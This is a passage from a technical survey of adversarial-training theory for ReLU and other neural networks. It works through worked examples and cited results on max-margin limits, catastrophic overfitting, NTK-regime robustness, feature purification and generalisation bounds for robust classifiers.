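Even from ordinary random starts, ReLU networks can converge to a solution that does not have the smallest norm. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro use two hidden units and the points $(1,\frac14)$ and $(-1,\frac14)$, both labelled $+1$. If the first unit starts active on both points with a positive output weight, and the second starts active on neither, the second gets no gradient and the first has to fit both points alone. The network then converges to the direction of $4(x_2)_+$, with a squared norm of 8, whereas a network with one unit for each point needs only 3.9. Shifting either point by 0.25 brings its score to zero in the first network, while the second requires a shift of 1.03. The ratio of the norms grows without bound as the two points approach opposite directions.

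With Gaussian starting weights, about 0.6% of runs start this way, counting those where the two units swap roles. A wide network is much more likely to have units that respond to only one of the points, so this failure should be rarer there. An $\ell_2$ attack with a radius below 0.25 does not prevent the failure if, at the start, the first unit is active and the second inactive throughout both perturbation balls. The network is then linear on both balls, and an $\ell_2$ attack doesn't change the limit of a linear classifier.

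Some extra conditions on the limit restore the guarantee. The table gives Vardi and colleagues' results for clean training by gradient flow. "Global" means that the limit has the largest normalised margin. "Local" means that no small change in the weights increases this margin, and "neither" means that there is a counterexample in which some small change does increase it.

| Network | Condition on the limit | Linear units | ReLU units |
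|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | none | global | neither |
| Two layers, some connections missing | none | neither | neither |
| Two layers, some connections missing | no hidden unit has all-zero weights | global | neither |
| Two layers, some connections missing | every example gives every hidden unit a nonzero input | global | local |
| Two layers, shared weights | every example gives every hidden unit a nonzero input | neither | neither |
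| Three or more layers, some connections missing | every example gives every hidden unit a nonzero input | neither | neither |

Shared weights matter in practice because convolutional networks apply one filter to many patches of an image. In the counterexample, an input has the patches $(4, 0.71)$ and $(-4, 0.71)$, and the filter starts as $(0,1)$ with equal output weights. The gradient contributions from the two large entries cancel, so the filter's weight on them stays at zero.

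### A margin in the weights, not in the inputs

Even a network with the largest normalised margin can have its decision boundary close to the training points. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers, the lower bound on that distance was $\varepsilon$ plus the lowest attacked score divided by the product of the layer norms. The squared layer norms add up to $\|\theta\|_2^2$, so their product is at most $(\|\theta\|_2^2/L)^{L/2}$ for the norms themselves. Hence

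$$\text{distance}\ \ge\ \varepsilon+L^{L/2}\,\frac{\tilde q_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

A clean example, with $\varepsilon=0$, shows how loose this bound can be. Take 3,000 mutually perpendicular inputs $x_i$ of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, half of them with each label, and two networks with one hidden layer that give every example a score of exactly 1:

- Network A computes the linear function $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $w=\sum_i y_ix_i/10{,}000$, using two ReLU units.
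- Network B has one unit per example and computes $\sum_i y_i\big(2\langle x_i,x\rangle/10{,}000-1\big)_+$. Each unit is active on only one of the inputs. Bias terms in the first layer keep the network homogeneous.

| | Squared weight norm | Normalised margin | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Network B | 6,001 | 0.00017 | 0.0003 | at least 25 |

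The bound ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Directly using the product of the layer norms raises the guarantee for network B only to 0.017.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses Network B to show that robust solutions exist. It also proves that clean training reaches only vulnerable networks, whatever their width, when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. A single vector along $\sum_i y_ix_i$, added to or subtracted from each input, flips the predicted label of every training example. For $m$ examples in $d$ dimensions with balanced labels, this vector's length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, while Network B withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions, but in the paper's experiments the same kind of perturbation also flipped almost all predicted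 labels in much larger datasets.

Adversarial training adds constraints that rule out network A once the $\ell_2$ radius exceeds 1.8, but the objective is still the norm of the weights. Among networks that resist perturbations up to $\varepsilon$, a small norm doesn't necessarily put the decision boundary much farther than $\varepsilon$ from the data. A falling loss doesn't show that this distance is growing either, because growing weights alone can lower the loss, as *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of EMR* (2022) points out.

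*MMA Training* (2018) proposes maximising the input distance directly by choosing a separate radius for each example. It shows that training with a fixed radius maximises a lower bound on an example's distance if the radius is smaller than that distance, and an upper bound if it is larger. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, the method gave higher average robust accuracy across a range of perturbation sizes.

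### Only the perturbations that the attack finds

When training uses FGSM, the theorem's constraints cover only FGSM examples. Such training often ends with accuracy against PGD suddenly dropping to 0%, which Wong, Rice and Kolter call catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The drop occurs on the training data itself, so it is not a failure to generalise.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records catastrophic overfitting in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR10, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255. Over one epoch, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Between two of the checkpoints saved every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell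 from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy against a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, which wrongly suggested that the network had become more robust.

These networks contain normalisation layers, which the theorem excludes, but the same conflict can arise within its scope. Take the network

$$\Phi(x)=2(x_1)_++2(-x_1)_+-\tfrac12(x_2)_+$$

and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1. The training points $(\frac12,0)$ and $(-\frac12,0)$ have label $+1$, and $(0,3)$ has label $-1$. FGSM moves the first point to $(-\frac12,0)$ and the second to $(\frac12,0)$, so each lands where the other was and still scores 1. It moves the third to $(0,2)$, where the score is $-1$. All three attacked scores, counted as positive when the network is right, equal 1. If the two layers have equal norms, the weights satisfy the KKT conditions for the FGSM examples exactly, with multipliers 2, 2 and $\frac12$ and the usual convention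 that ReLU has derivative zero at zero.

However, the point $(0,1)$ lies within the perturbation balls of both positive examples, and its score is $-\frac12$. FGSM steps over the misclassified region around it. PGD with steps of 0.25, starting from $(0.3,0.2)$, reaches a misclassified point after one step. Doubling all the weights raises the scores of the FGSM examples to 4 and lowers the score at $(0,1)$ to $-2$. As the weights grow in this direction, the FGSM loss goes to zero while the true worst-case loss goes to infinity.

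A network without bias terms cannot be fully robust here, because it outputs zero at the origin, which lies in two of the balls. With biases in the first layer, a homogeneous network can compute $\frac32-x_2$, which classifies every point in all three balls correctly.

This overshooting also occurs in real training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some perturbed examples have a lower loss than the clean originals, and that a few of them appear before the collapse. In the small network, FGSM with a radius of 1.2 has the same effect, since it moves $(\frac12,0)$ to $(-0.7,0)$ and raises the score from 1 to 1.4.

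The theorem's main premise is that the network classifies every attacked training example correctly. This is easier when the attack is weak, so the theorem can apply to a network because catastrophic overfitting has made its training attack ineffective.

Pan attributes the collapse to the training loss being nearly the same at the robust weights and the collapsed ones. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights, he found that the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its PGD accuracy. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. The two accounts may be compatible, since one concerns the path of the weights and the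 other what the network learns.

Random starting points for the attack only postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevent it with a penalty that keeps input gradients aligned within the perturbation ball, which requires extra computation. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out data drops. Together with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in all his runs, whereas half of the CIFAR10 runs without resets collapsed. Resetting the weights did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, in which the average drifts too.

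### Step size, homogeneity and zero loss

Lv and Zhu's result for nonlinear networks assumes gradient flow, whereas real training takes finite steps. For clean data, Cai, Zhou and colleagues remove this assumption in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Their theorem allows any fixed step size $\eta$, provided the loss at some point falls below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to $1/\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. The theorem requires scores that are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU. It would also exclude the exact attack on a smooth network, because the attacked score has a kink wherever the worst perturbation jumps from one point to another. Feng and Paudice show that this obstacle is real with a linear example in which the adversarial loss rises infinitely often at any constant step size.

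In the same work, Cai and colleagues also relax exact homogeneity by allowing an error in Euler's identity, $\langle\nabla_\theta\Phi,\theta\rangle=M\Phi$ for order $M$, that grows more slowly than $\|\theta\|_2^M$. This covers bias terms, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU, so it applies to standard residual networks without batch normalisation. It excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, and therefore ordinary transformers. Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, treat networks with normalisation layers under a different definition that lets groups of weights scale with different powers.

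For a near-homogeneous network, the analysis also requires more than perfect training accuracy at the start. Every training score must exceed a bound on the difference between the network and its homogeneous part, so that the homogeneous part alone classifies every example correctly. From then on, gradient flow increases a modified margin and the weights converge in direction. The proof that the limit is a KKT point also requires the scores to be continuously differentiable in the weights.

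These extensions concern clean training, but part of the result for gradient flow should carry over to the exact attack. Wherever the attacked score is differentiable, its gradient is a subgradient (a generalised gradient) of the network's score at a worst perturbation. The attacked score therefore satisfies the same near-homogeneity inequality, if that inequality holds throughout the perturbation balls. Margin growth and directional convergence then follow as for clean data. The KKT part does not carry over, because of the kinks. For FGSM and PGD, even margin growth is an open question, because their perturbations can jump as the weights change.

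Some earlier proofs for clean training assumed that the loss goes to zero, but the theorem of Lyu and Li and its adversarial version require only that the loss fall below a threshold at least once. *Watch Your Step* (2026), a study of Adam, notes that analyses of homogeneous models still assume that the network fits all the training data with a positive margin at some point in training. No extension can remove this condition entirely, because without it there is no positive margin to maximise. The condition is much harder to meet under a strong attack than on clean data.

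## What adversarially trained ReLU networks provably learn

The KKT theorem for homogeneous networks assumes that training has already fitted every attacked example, and it describes only the limit of training. Other analyses start from random weights and prove that adversarial training reaches a low loss or learns particular features, but they need strong assumptions about the width of the network or the structure of the data.

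### Very wide networks fit the attacked examples

In a very wide network, tiny shifts in all the weights can together change the output substantially. Near the starting weights, the output is therefore almost linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input. Researchers call training that stays in this region lazy and the linearised model the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study networks with $m$ hidden units,

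$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\sigma(\langle w_s,x\rangle),$$

with inputs of length 1, fixed output signs $a_s=\pm1$ and a smooth activation $\sigma$. Let $W^*$ have the lowest worst-case training loss among all hidden weights within a total distance $R$ of the start. If $m$ is at least of order $R^4/\tau^2$, adversarial training comes within $\tau$ of that loss at some step. The proof treats the attacker as an opponent who may choose new inputs in every round:

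1. On the inputs of round $t$, the loss is a convex function of an almost linear function of the weights, so it is almost convex in the weights. A gradient step therefore moves the weights towards $W^*$ whenever their loss exceeds that of $W^*$ on the same inputs.
2. The loss of $W^*$ on those inputs is at most its worst-case loss $L_*(W^*)$, whichever attack produced them.
3. Adding up the changes in squared distance over $T$ steps of size $\eta$, with gradients of length at most $G$, shows that the average excess over $L_*(W^*)$ is at most $\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$, plus a small error from the nonlinearity.

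Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth when training includes an extra step that projects the weights back into the allowed region. In both cases, the guarantee holds only for the attack used in training.

The argument doesn't show that $L_*(W^*)$ is small. Gao and colleagues assume that some function in the NTK model fits every perturbed copy of every training point, and the width they can then guarantee grows exponentially with the input dimension. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential dependence for ReLU networks when the training points are well separated. Suppose all inputs have length 1, any two are at least $\delta$ apart, and the $\ell_2$ attack has radius $\rho<\delta/2$. A perturbed copy of $x_i$ has an inner product of at least $1-\rho^2/2$ with $x_i$ and at most $1-(\delta-\rho)^2/2$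 with any other training point. The gap between these bounds is $\frac12\delta(\delta-2\rho)$. Zhang and colleagues approximate a step function across this gap with a low-degree polynomial $q$, so that

$$f^*(x)=\sum_i y_i\,q(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$$

is close to $y_i$ throughout the ball around $x_i$. A wide ReLU network near its random start can imitate this function. With $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$, the required width is polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$. For random inputs $\delta$ is about 1.22, and at $\rho=0.05$ this gives $\gamma\approx1.4$. At $\gamma=0.1$, however, the width grows at least like the tenth power of $n$.

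The function $f^*$ recognises each training point separately, so the proof doesn't imply robustness on new inputs. Robust memorisation also needs a larger model than ordinary memorisation. Gao and colleagues prove that any class of classifiers able to fit arbitrary labels on $n$ separated points, and throughout the perturbation ball around each point, has a VC dimension (a measure of capacity) of at least order $nd$. Without perturbations, order $n\log n$ is enough. For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, $nd$ is about 150 million and $n\log n$ is about 540,000.

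These theorems bound the loss after finitely many steps, when the weights are still close to their initial values. They don't show that training converges to the robust max-margin solution, because the margin describes the direction of the weights once they have grown far beyond those values.

### Why lazy training can leave a network vulnerable

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) appears to prove the opposite. It considers the same kind of network, with ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights of variance 1 and independent random output signs, and allows each hidden weight vector to move by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ for a constant $C_0$. With high probability, a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ from a fixed input of length 1 changes the predicted label of every network in this region. The robust test error at such radii is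 therefore at least 90% for any data distribution on the sphere.

The output at a given input is of order 1, while its gradient with respect to the input has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$ at initialization, because it is a sum of many random weight vectors. Training within the allowed region changes the output by at most $C_0$ and changes the gradient far too little to cancel this length. A step of order $1/\sqrt d$ against the gradient is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. This holds for any training algorithm that keeps the weights in the region, so adversarial training also fails under that condition.

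Wang and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists, bound the loss only relative to the best network nearby, and bound only the training loss. The last reason can't resolve the apparent contradiction, because the negative theorem applies to any fixed input, including a training point. Two other differences between the settings matter more.

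- **The starting function.** Gao and colleagues start hidden units in identical pairs with opposite output signs. The output and its input gradient are then exactly zero at the start, so the long random gradient never exists. Wang and colleagues call this difference potentially unimportant, but a small example suggests otherwise. Take the inputs $(1,0,\ldots,0)$ and its reflection, with opposite labels, and move every $w_s$ by $a_sc/\sqrt m$ along the first axis. In a wide ReLU network this adds about $\frac c2x_1$ to the output. From the paired start, $\frac c2x_1$ is the whole function, and its boundary is at distance about 1 from both points. From independent signs, the same movement leaves the random function in place, and a step of order $1/\sqrt d$ still fools the network.
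- **The distance moved.** Zhang and colleagues use smaller output weights, which shrink the random starting function by a factor of $m^{1/3}$. In the scaling of Wang and colleagues, each hidden vector may then move by $R/m^{1/6}$ instead of $C_0/\sqrt m$. With a million hidden units, this is $100R/C_0$ times as far.

Both results can therefore be true. A wide network whose weights stay near their starting values can be robust if its random starting function is small compared with what training adds. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) similarly concludes that lazily trained networks with a large random initialisation inherit extra non-robustness from it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further.

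The negative theorem is also asymptotic. It requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If the unspecified constants were 1, no width would satisfy both bounds until $d$ reached roughly 3 million. The experiments found that perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$ fool trained networks, and they are better evidence than the theorem for ordinary sizes.

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* proves that adversarial training of shallow networks near initialisation, with early stopping, can achieve the optimal adversarial test error for general data distributions. The proof assumes an idealised attacker that always finds the worst perturbation.

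### Feature purification

Lazy analyses can't explain what hidden units learn, because the units barely change. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse training in which they change completely. Each input is a sparse combination of hidden features,

$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where the columns $M_1,\ldots,M_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors, about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, and $\xi$ is noise. The nonzero entries typically have size $1/\sqrt k$, and the label is the sign of $\langle w^\star,z\rangle$, where every entry of $w^\star$ is of order 1. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with thresholds. The thresholds rise on a fixed schedule, and a penalty keeps the weights from growing without bound.

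The first theorem concerns clean training. From random starting weights, many hidden units come to specialise in a single feature, but with a contamination:

$$w_i\ \approx\ \Theta(1)\,M_j+\Theta\!\Big(\frac kd\Big)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

The sum is a dense mixture of all the other features. The network classifies almost all clean test inputs correctly, but small $\ell_2$ perturbations along $Mw^\star$ make it misclassify almost all of them. More data or longer training doesn't make the network robust to these perturbations.

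Gradient descent creates the mixture because it strengthens any direction that correlates with the label. The component of a unit's update along $Mw^\star$ is an average of terms proportional to $y\langle w^\star,z\rangle$, which are never negative because $y$ is the sign of $\langle w^\star,z\rangle$. The direction therefore keeps accumulating, even if training starts from pure features. Training on clean inputs does not remove it, because a sparse input hardly overlaps with a dense mixture.

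By a rough estimate, the mixture is harmful because it lets a perturbation of the same length shift the output further. A perturbation of length $r$ along $Mw^\star$ changes the response of each of the roughly $k$ active units by about $kr/\sqrt d$. These changes add up, so the output shifts by about $k^2r/\sqrt d$. With pure features, the best attack shifts it by only about $\sqrt k\,r$. At $k=d^{0.36}$, the value Allen-Zhu and Li use to state their theorems, the ratio of the two shifts is $d^{0.04}$. This is only 1.7 for a million dimensions, so the difference between clean and adversarial training is proven only for a narrow range of radii.

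Within that range, adversarial training removes the effect of the mixtures. Training the clean-trained network further on FGM examples gives it almost perfect accuracy on new data against every $\ell_2$ perturbation of the same radius. The total squared change in the hidden weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length. The fooling direction doesn't depend on the random start, which also explains why adversarial examples transfer between independently trained networks.

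Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training purifies the features that clean training found, rather than learning new robust features or discarding existing ones. Consistent with this, adversarial training in their CIFAR10 experiments took a ResNet-34 from above 80% clean and 0% robust accuracy to above 65% clean and above 42% robust, while most of its weight vectors kept roughly the same direction. But these runs started from clean-trained weights, which makes small changes more likely. Training from random weights could reach quite different features.

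On the same data, lazy training is less robust than feature learning. Every NTK model of polynomial size has a robust error of almost 50% or more under $\ell_\infty$ attacks much smaller than those the adversarially trained network withstands, even when the clean data are linearly separable. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for polynomial-width networks doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a fixed training set.

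The penalty keeps the weights finite, so this solution is not the limit in the KKT theorem. It also differs from the linear case, where an $\ell_2$ attack never changes the direction that clean training converges to.

### Robust and non-robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, consider data on which clean training learns non-robust features instead of robust ones. Each input consists of many patches, like an image. Each class $j$ has a robust feature $u_j$ and a non-robust feature $v_j$, and all these features are perpendicular to each other. In an input of class $y$, a few patches contain $\alpha u_y$ and the rest contain $\beta v_y$, each with added noise, where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$. The $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ lies between $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so an attack can erase a non-robust feature but only weaken a robust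 one. The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU, which in the version below is $z^3/3$ for inputs between 0 and 1 and linear above that.

Their theorems state that both kinds of training classify new clean data well, but that clean training ends with almost no robust accuracy and adversarial training with almost perfect robust accuracy. The proof follows how much of each feature the filters contain. Two filters for the correct class, $Au$ and $Bv$, show the mechanism. Use the values from the simulations of Li and Li: one robust patch with $\alpha=2$, fifteen non-robust patches with $\beta=1$, and $\varepsilon=1.2$. Leave out the noise, start from $A=B=0.01$, and measure time so that the initial slope of the loss is 1. Early in clean training,

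$$\dot A=\alpha^3A^2=8A^2,\qquad \dot B=15\,\beta^3B^2=15B^2 .$$

Because each filter grows at a rate proportional to its square, the faster one gets far ahead. When $B$ reaches 0.4, at time 6.5, $A$ is only 0.021. The loss then falls and both filters slow down. The normalised margin on this example is largest when $A:B=2:15$, so the margin-maximising network would also rely mostly on the non-robust feature. Clean training would approach that ratio only after the loss had fallen below $10^{-500}$. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* proves that plain gradient descent converges slowly to a robust margin in another nonlinear network.

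Adversarial training in this analysis takes one gradient step on each input, of size $\tilde\eta=1000$, to lower the score of the correct class, and clips the result to the allowed ball. The equations become

$$\dot A=8A^2\big(1-\min\{0.6,\,2000A^3\}\big)^3,\qquad \dot B=15B^2\big(1-1000B^3\big)^3 .$$

The bracket for $B$ reaches zero at $B=0.1$, where the attack erases the non-robust feature. The bracket for $A$ never falls below $0.4$, because $\varepsilon$ is 60% of $\alpha$. So $B$ grows first and levels off just below 0.1. The filter for the robust feature keeps growing, overtakes $B$ at about time 24 and reaches 0.5 at about time 40. Li and Li see the same two phases in simulations with 100 filters, where robust accuracy stays at zero until roughly epoch 150 and then rises.

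The first phase depends on the chosen attack. While the weights are small, the gradient is also small, so the perturbation is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. A full-strength attack would erase the non-robust feature from the start, and $B$ would not grow. In either case $A$ eventually dominates, and $A$ is also the direction with the largest margin when the attacker can only lower the correct class's score. To that extent, the result matches the robust max-margin picture.

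However, the robustness claim in the printed theorem is too strong, because an attacker can also raise the score of a wrong class. Adding $\varepsilon u_{y'}$ to each of the many non-robust patches inserts the robust feature of another class $y'$. If each class $j$ has the filter $Au_j$, with the same large $A$, the wrong class then scores about $15\times1.2A=18A$ in the example, and the correct class about $2A$. The same happens under the general assumptions, which make the non-robust patches numerous enough to outweigh the strong ones. The training attack never produces such inputs, and the PGD attack used to measure robust accuracy in the simulations may miss them, because a filter that doesn't respond to a patch has almost no gradient there. The theorem therefore supports robustness to attacks that weaken the true features, but not to every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$.

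On image datasets, Li and Li built a non-robust version of each image from the internal representations of a clean-trained network, and a robust version from those of an adversarially trained network. Networks mainly learned the non-robust versions under clean training, and adversarial training shifted learning towards the robust ones. This result is partly true by construction, since clean-trained networks defined which features count as non-robust.

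### Guarantees for whole training runs and noisy labels

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, bound the number of steps adversarial training needs to succeed on linearly separable data, for two-layer networks of any width and with any starting weights. They also change the objective of the PGD attack by reflecting the loss $\ell$ about the origin, which replaces $\ell(z)$ with $-\ell(-z)$ for an example with score $z$. Steps proportional to the gradient then don't shrink as the network becomes confident. At $z=10$, the slope of the logistic loss is 0.00005 in absolute value, while that of its reflection is almost 1. Using the reflected loss lets them prove that the attack converges. Their bound doesn't establish that the trained network has the robust max-margin direction. Linear separability is also a restrictive assumption, since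 a linear classifier could already fit such data.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit every attacked training example, including mislabelled ones, and still achieve near-optimal clean and robust error. The result holds for data from two noisy clusters under moderate $\ell_p$ perturbations.

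A calculation shows how this happens and why the perturbations have to be moderate. The two cluster centres are at $\pm\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 10 in 10,000 dimensions, and every coordinate has added noise of variance 1. Of the 100 training examples, 10 have the wrong label. Their noise vectors have length about 100 and are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can fit each wrong label through that example's own noise. If the maximum $\ell_2$-margin classifier gives every training example a score of 1 for its assigned label, it gives a new example an average score of 0.4 for its true class, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it classifies almost every new example correctly.

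The training margin is about 12, so adversarial training at any smaller $\ell_2$ radius converges to this same direction, and the benign solution is the robust max-margin classifier. But on new data, an attack of radius 2 causes errors on about 0.2% of examples, and an attack of radius 5 causes errors on more than half. The margin on memorised noise is a poor predictor of the margin on new inputs.

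*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) extends the result to two-layer networks with smooth or non-smooth activations. For a mixture distribution with label noise, it proves that adversarial training drives the robust training loss to zero while the robust test error stays near its optimum. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for simplified transformers when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are moderate. Both results bound errors, but neither shows that the solution maximises the margin.

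In the cluster example, clean training would converge to the same classifier. In other settings, benign overfitting of clean data leaves a model vulnerable. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in overparameterised linear regression, the smallest-norm solution that fits noisy but adversarially unperturbed data is always vulnerable when the overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. They find the same in two-layer NTK models.

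The benign theorems don't describe image classifiers well. *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) cites CIFAR10 results with clean test accuracy above 80% but robust test accuracy of about 50%. Memorisation is one proposed cause of the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Zhang, Wang and Arora, in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, criticise earlier generalisation theory for relying on the NTK regime or on restrictive data assumptions, such as noisy linear separability, and instead analyse two-layer networks with smooth activations. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent under $\ell_2$ attacks.

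## How well the selected solution resists attacks on new data

The convergence theory for linear classifiers describes how far the training points lie from the decision boundary. The cluster example in the previous section showed that this distance can be a poor guide to how well the classifier resists attacks on new inputs.

An $\ell_p$ attack can flip a linear classifier's answer on an input $x$ exactly when $|\langle w,x\rangle|\le\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. If the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians, the score has standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, so the share of new inputs on which the attack succeeds in flipping the answer is

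$$P(|Z|\le t),\qquad t=\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For $\ell_2$ attacks $t=\varepsilon$ whatever the weights are. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ lies between 1, when a single weight is nonzero, and $\sqrt d$, when all weights have the same size. With $d=8{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack flips 8% of the answers of a classifier with one nonzero weight. If the weights look like Gaussian noise, the ratio is about 71, and the attack flips practically all of them. A robust classifier therefore needs weights that point in roughly the right direction and are also concentrated on few coordinates.

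### Where the dimension factor comes from

The same ratio appears in bounds that make no assumption about the data distribution. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. One gives each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, finds the function $f$ in the class with the largest average of $\sigma_if(x_i)$, and takes the mean over all choices of signs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class that gives each training point a worst-case score of at least 1 has a robust test error of at most

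$$2\tilde{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ is the complexity of the worst-case scores.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, determined $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ for linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, up to a constant factor. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to every $\ell_p$ attack. For weights with $\|w\|_r\le W$, their upper bound is

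$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}\ \le\ \mathfrak R+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max\big(1,\ d^{\,1/p^*-1/r}\big),$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity of the same class without an attack. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, still list this as the best known result for linear classes.

The derivation is short. With $z_i=y_ix_i$, the worst-case score of example $i$ is $\langle w,z_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. Averaging with random signs gives

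$$\Big\langle w,\ \frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iz_i\Big\rangle-\varepsilon\,\bar\sigma\,\|w\|_{p^*},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean of the signs. The first term produces $\mathfrak R$. The attack term is the same for all examples, so the signs affect it only through $\bar\sigma$, which is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$. When $\bar\sigma$ is negative, which happens about half the time, the class can raise the average by choosing weights with the largest possible dual norm. Within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $W$, the largest $\ell_1$ norm is $W\sqrt d$, which $w=(W/\sqrt d,\ldots,W/\sqrt d)$ attains. Within an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $W$ it is just $W$. That is the whole source of the factor $\sqrt d$ for $\ell_2$-bounded weights under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

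Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ that is within a factor of 2.5 of the upper bound. They recommend penalising an $\ell_r$ norm of the weights with $r\le p^*$, which means the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Yin and colleagues tested an $\ell_1$ penalty against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on linear classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test error, and the gap grew with the input dimension.

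The lower bound shows that some classifier in the $\ell_2$ ball can do much worse on new data than on the training data, but gradient descent may not select that classifier. Other measures of difficulty differ on whether an attack makes learning harder. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not grow under attack. They also cite Schmidt and colleagues, who found that learning to separate two spherical Gaussian clusters takes a constant number of examples without an attack and about $\sqrt d$ with one.

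### Sparse and dense problems

Comparing the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls at the same radius $W$ is not a fair test, because the $\ell_1$ ball is much smaller and may contain no good classifier. The limits of training make a better comparison. Scaled to a lowest worst-case score of 1, the solution that steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm reaches has an $\ell_r$ norm of $1/\gamma_{r,\infty}(\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma_{r,\infty}(\varepsilon)$ is the robust margin for that norm. Leaving out the last term and the small cost of not knowing the norm in advance, the bounds on the robust test error become

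$$\text{gradient descent: }\ \frac{2\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\gamma_{2,\infty}(\varepsilon)\sqrt n},\qquad \text{coordinate descent: }\ \frac{2\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}+\varepsilon}{\gamma_{1,\infty}(\varepsilon)\sqrt n}.$$

Coordinate descent has the smaller numerator, but also the smaller margin, since $\|w\|_1\ge\|w\|_2$ for every $w$. The balance depends on the data.

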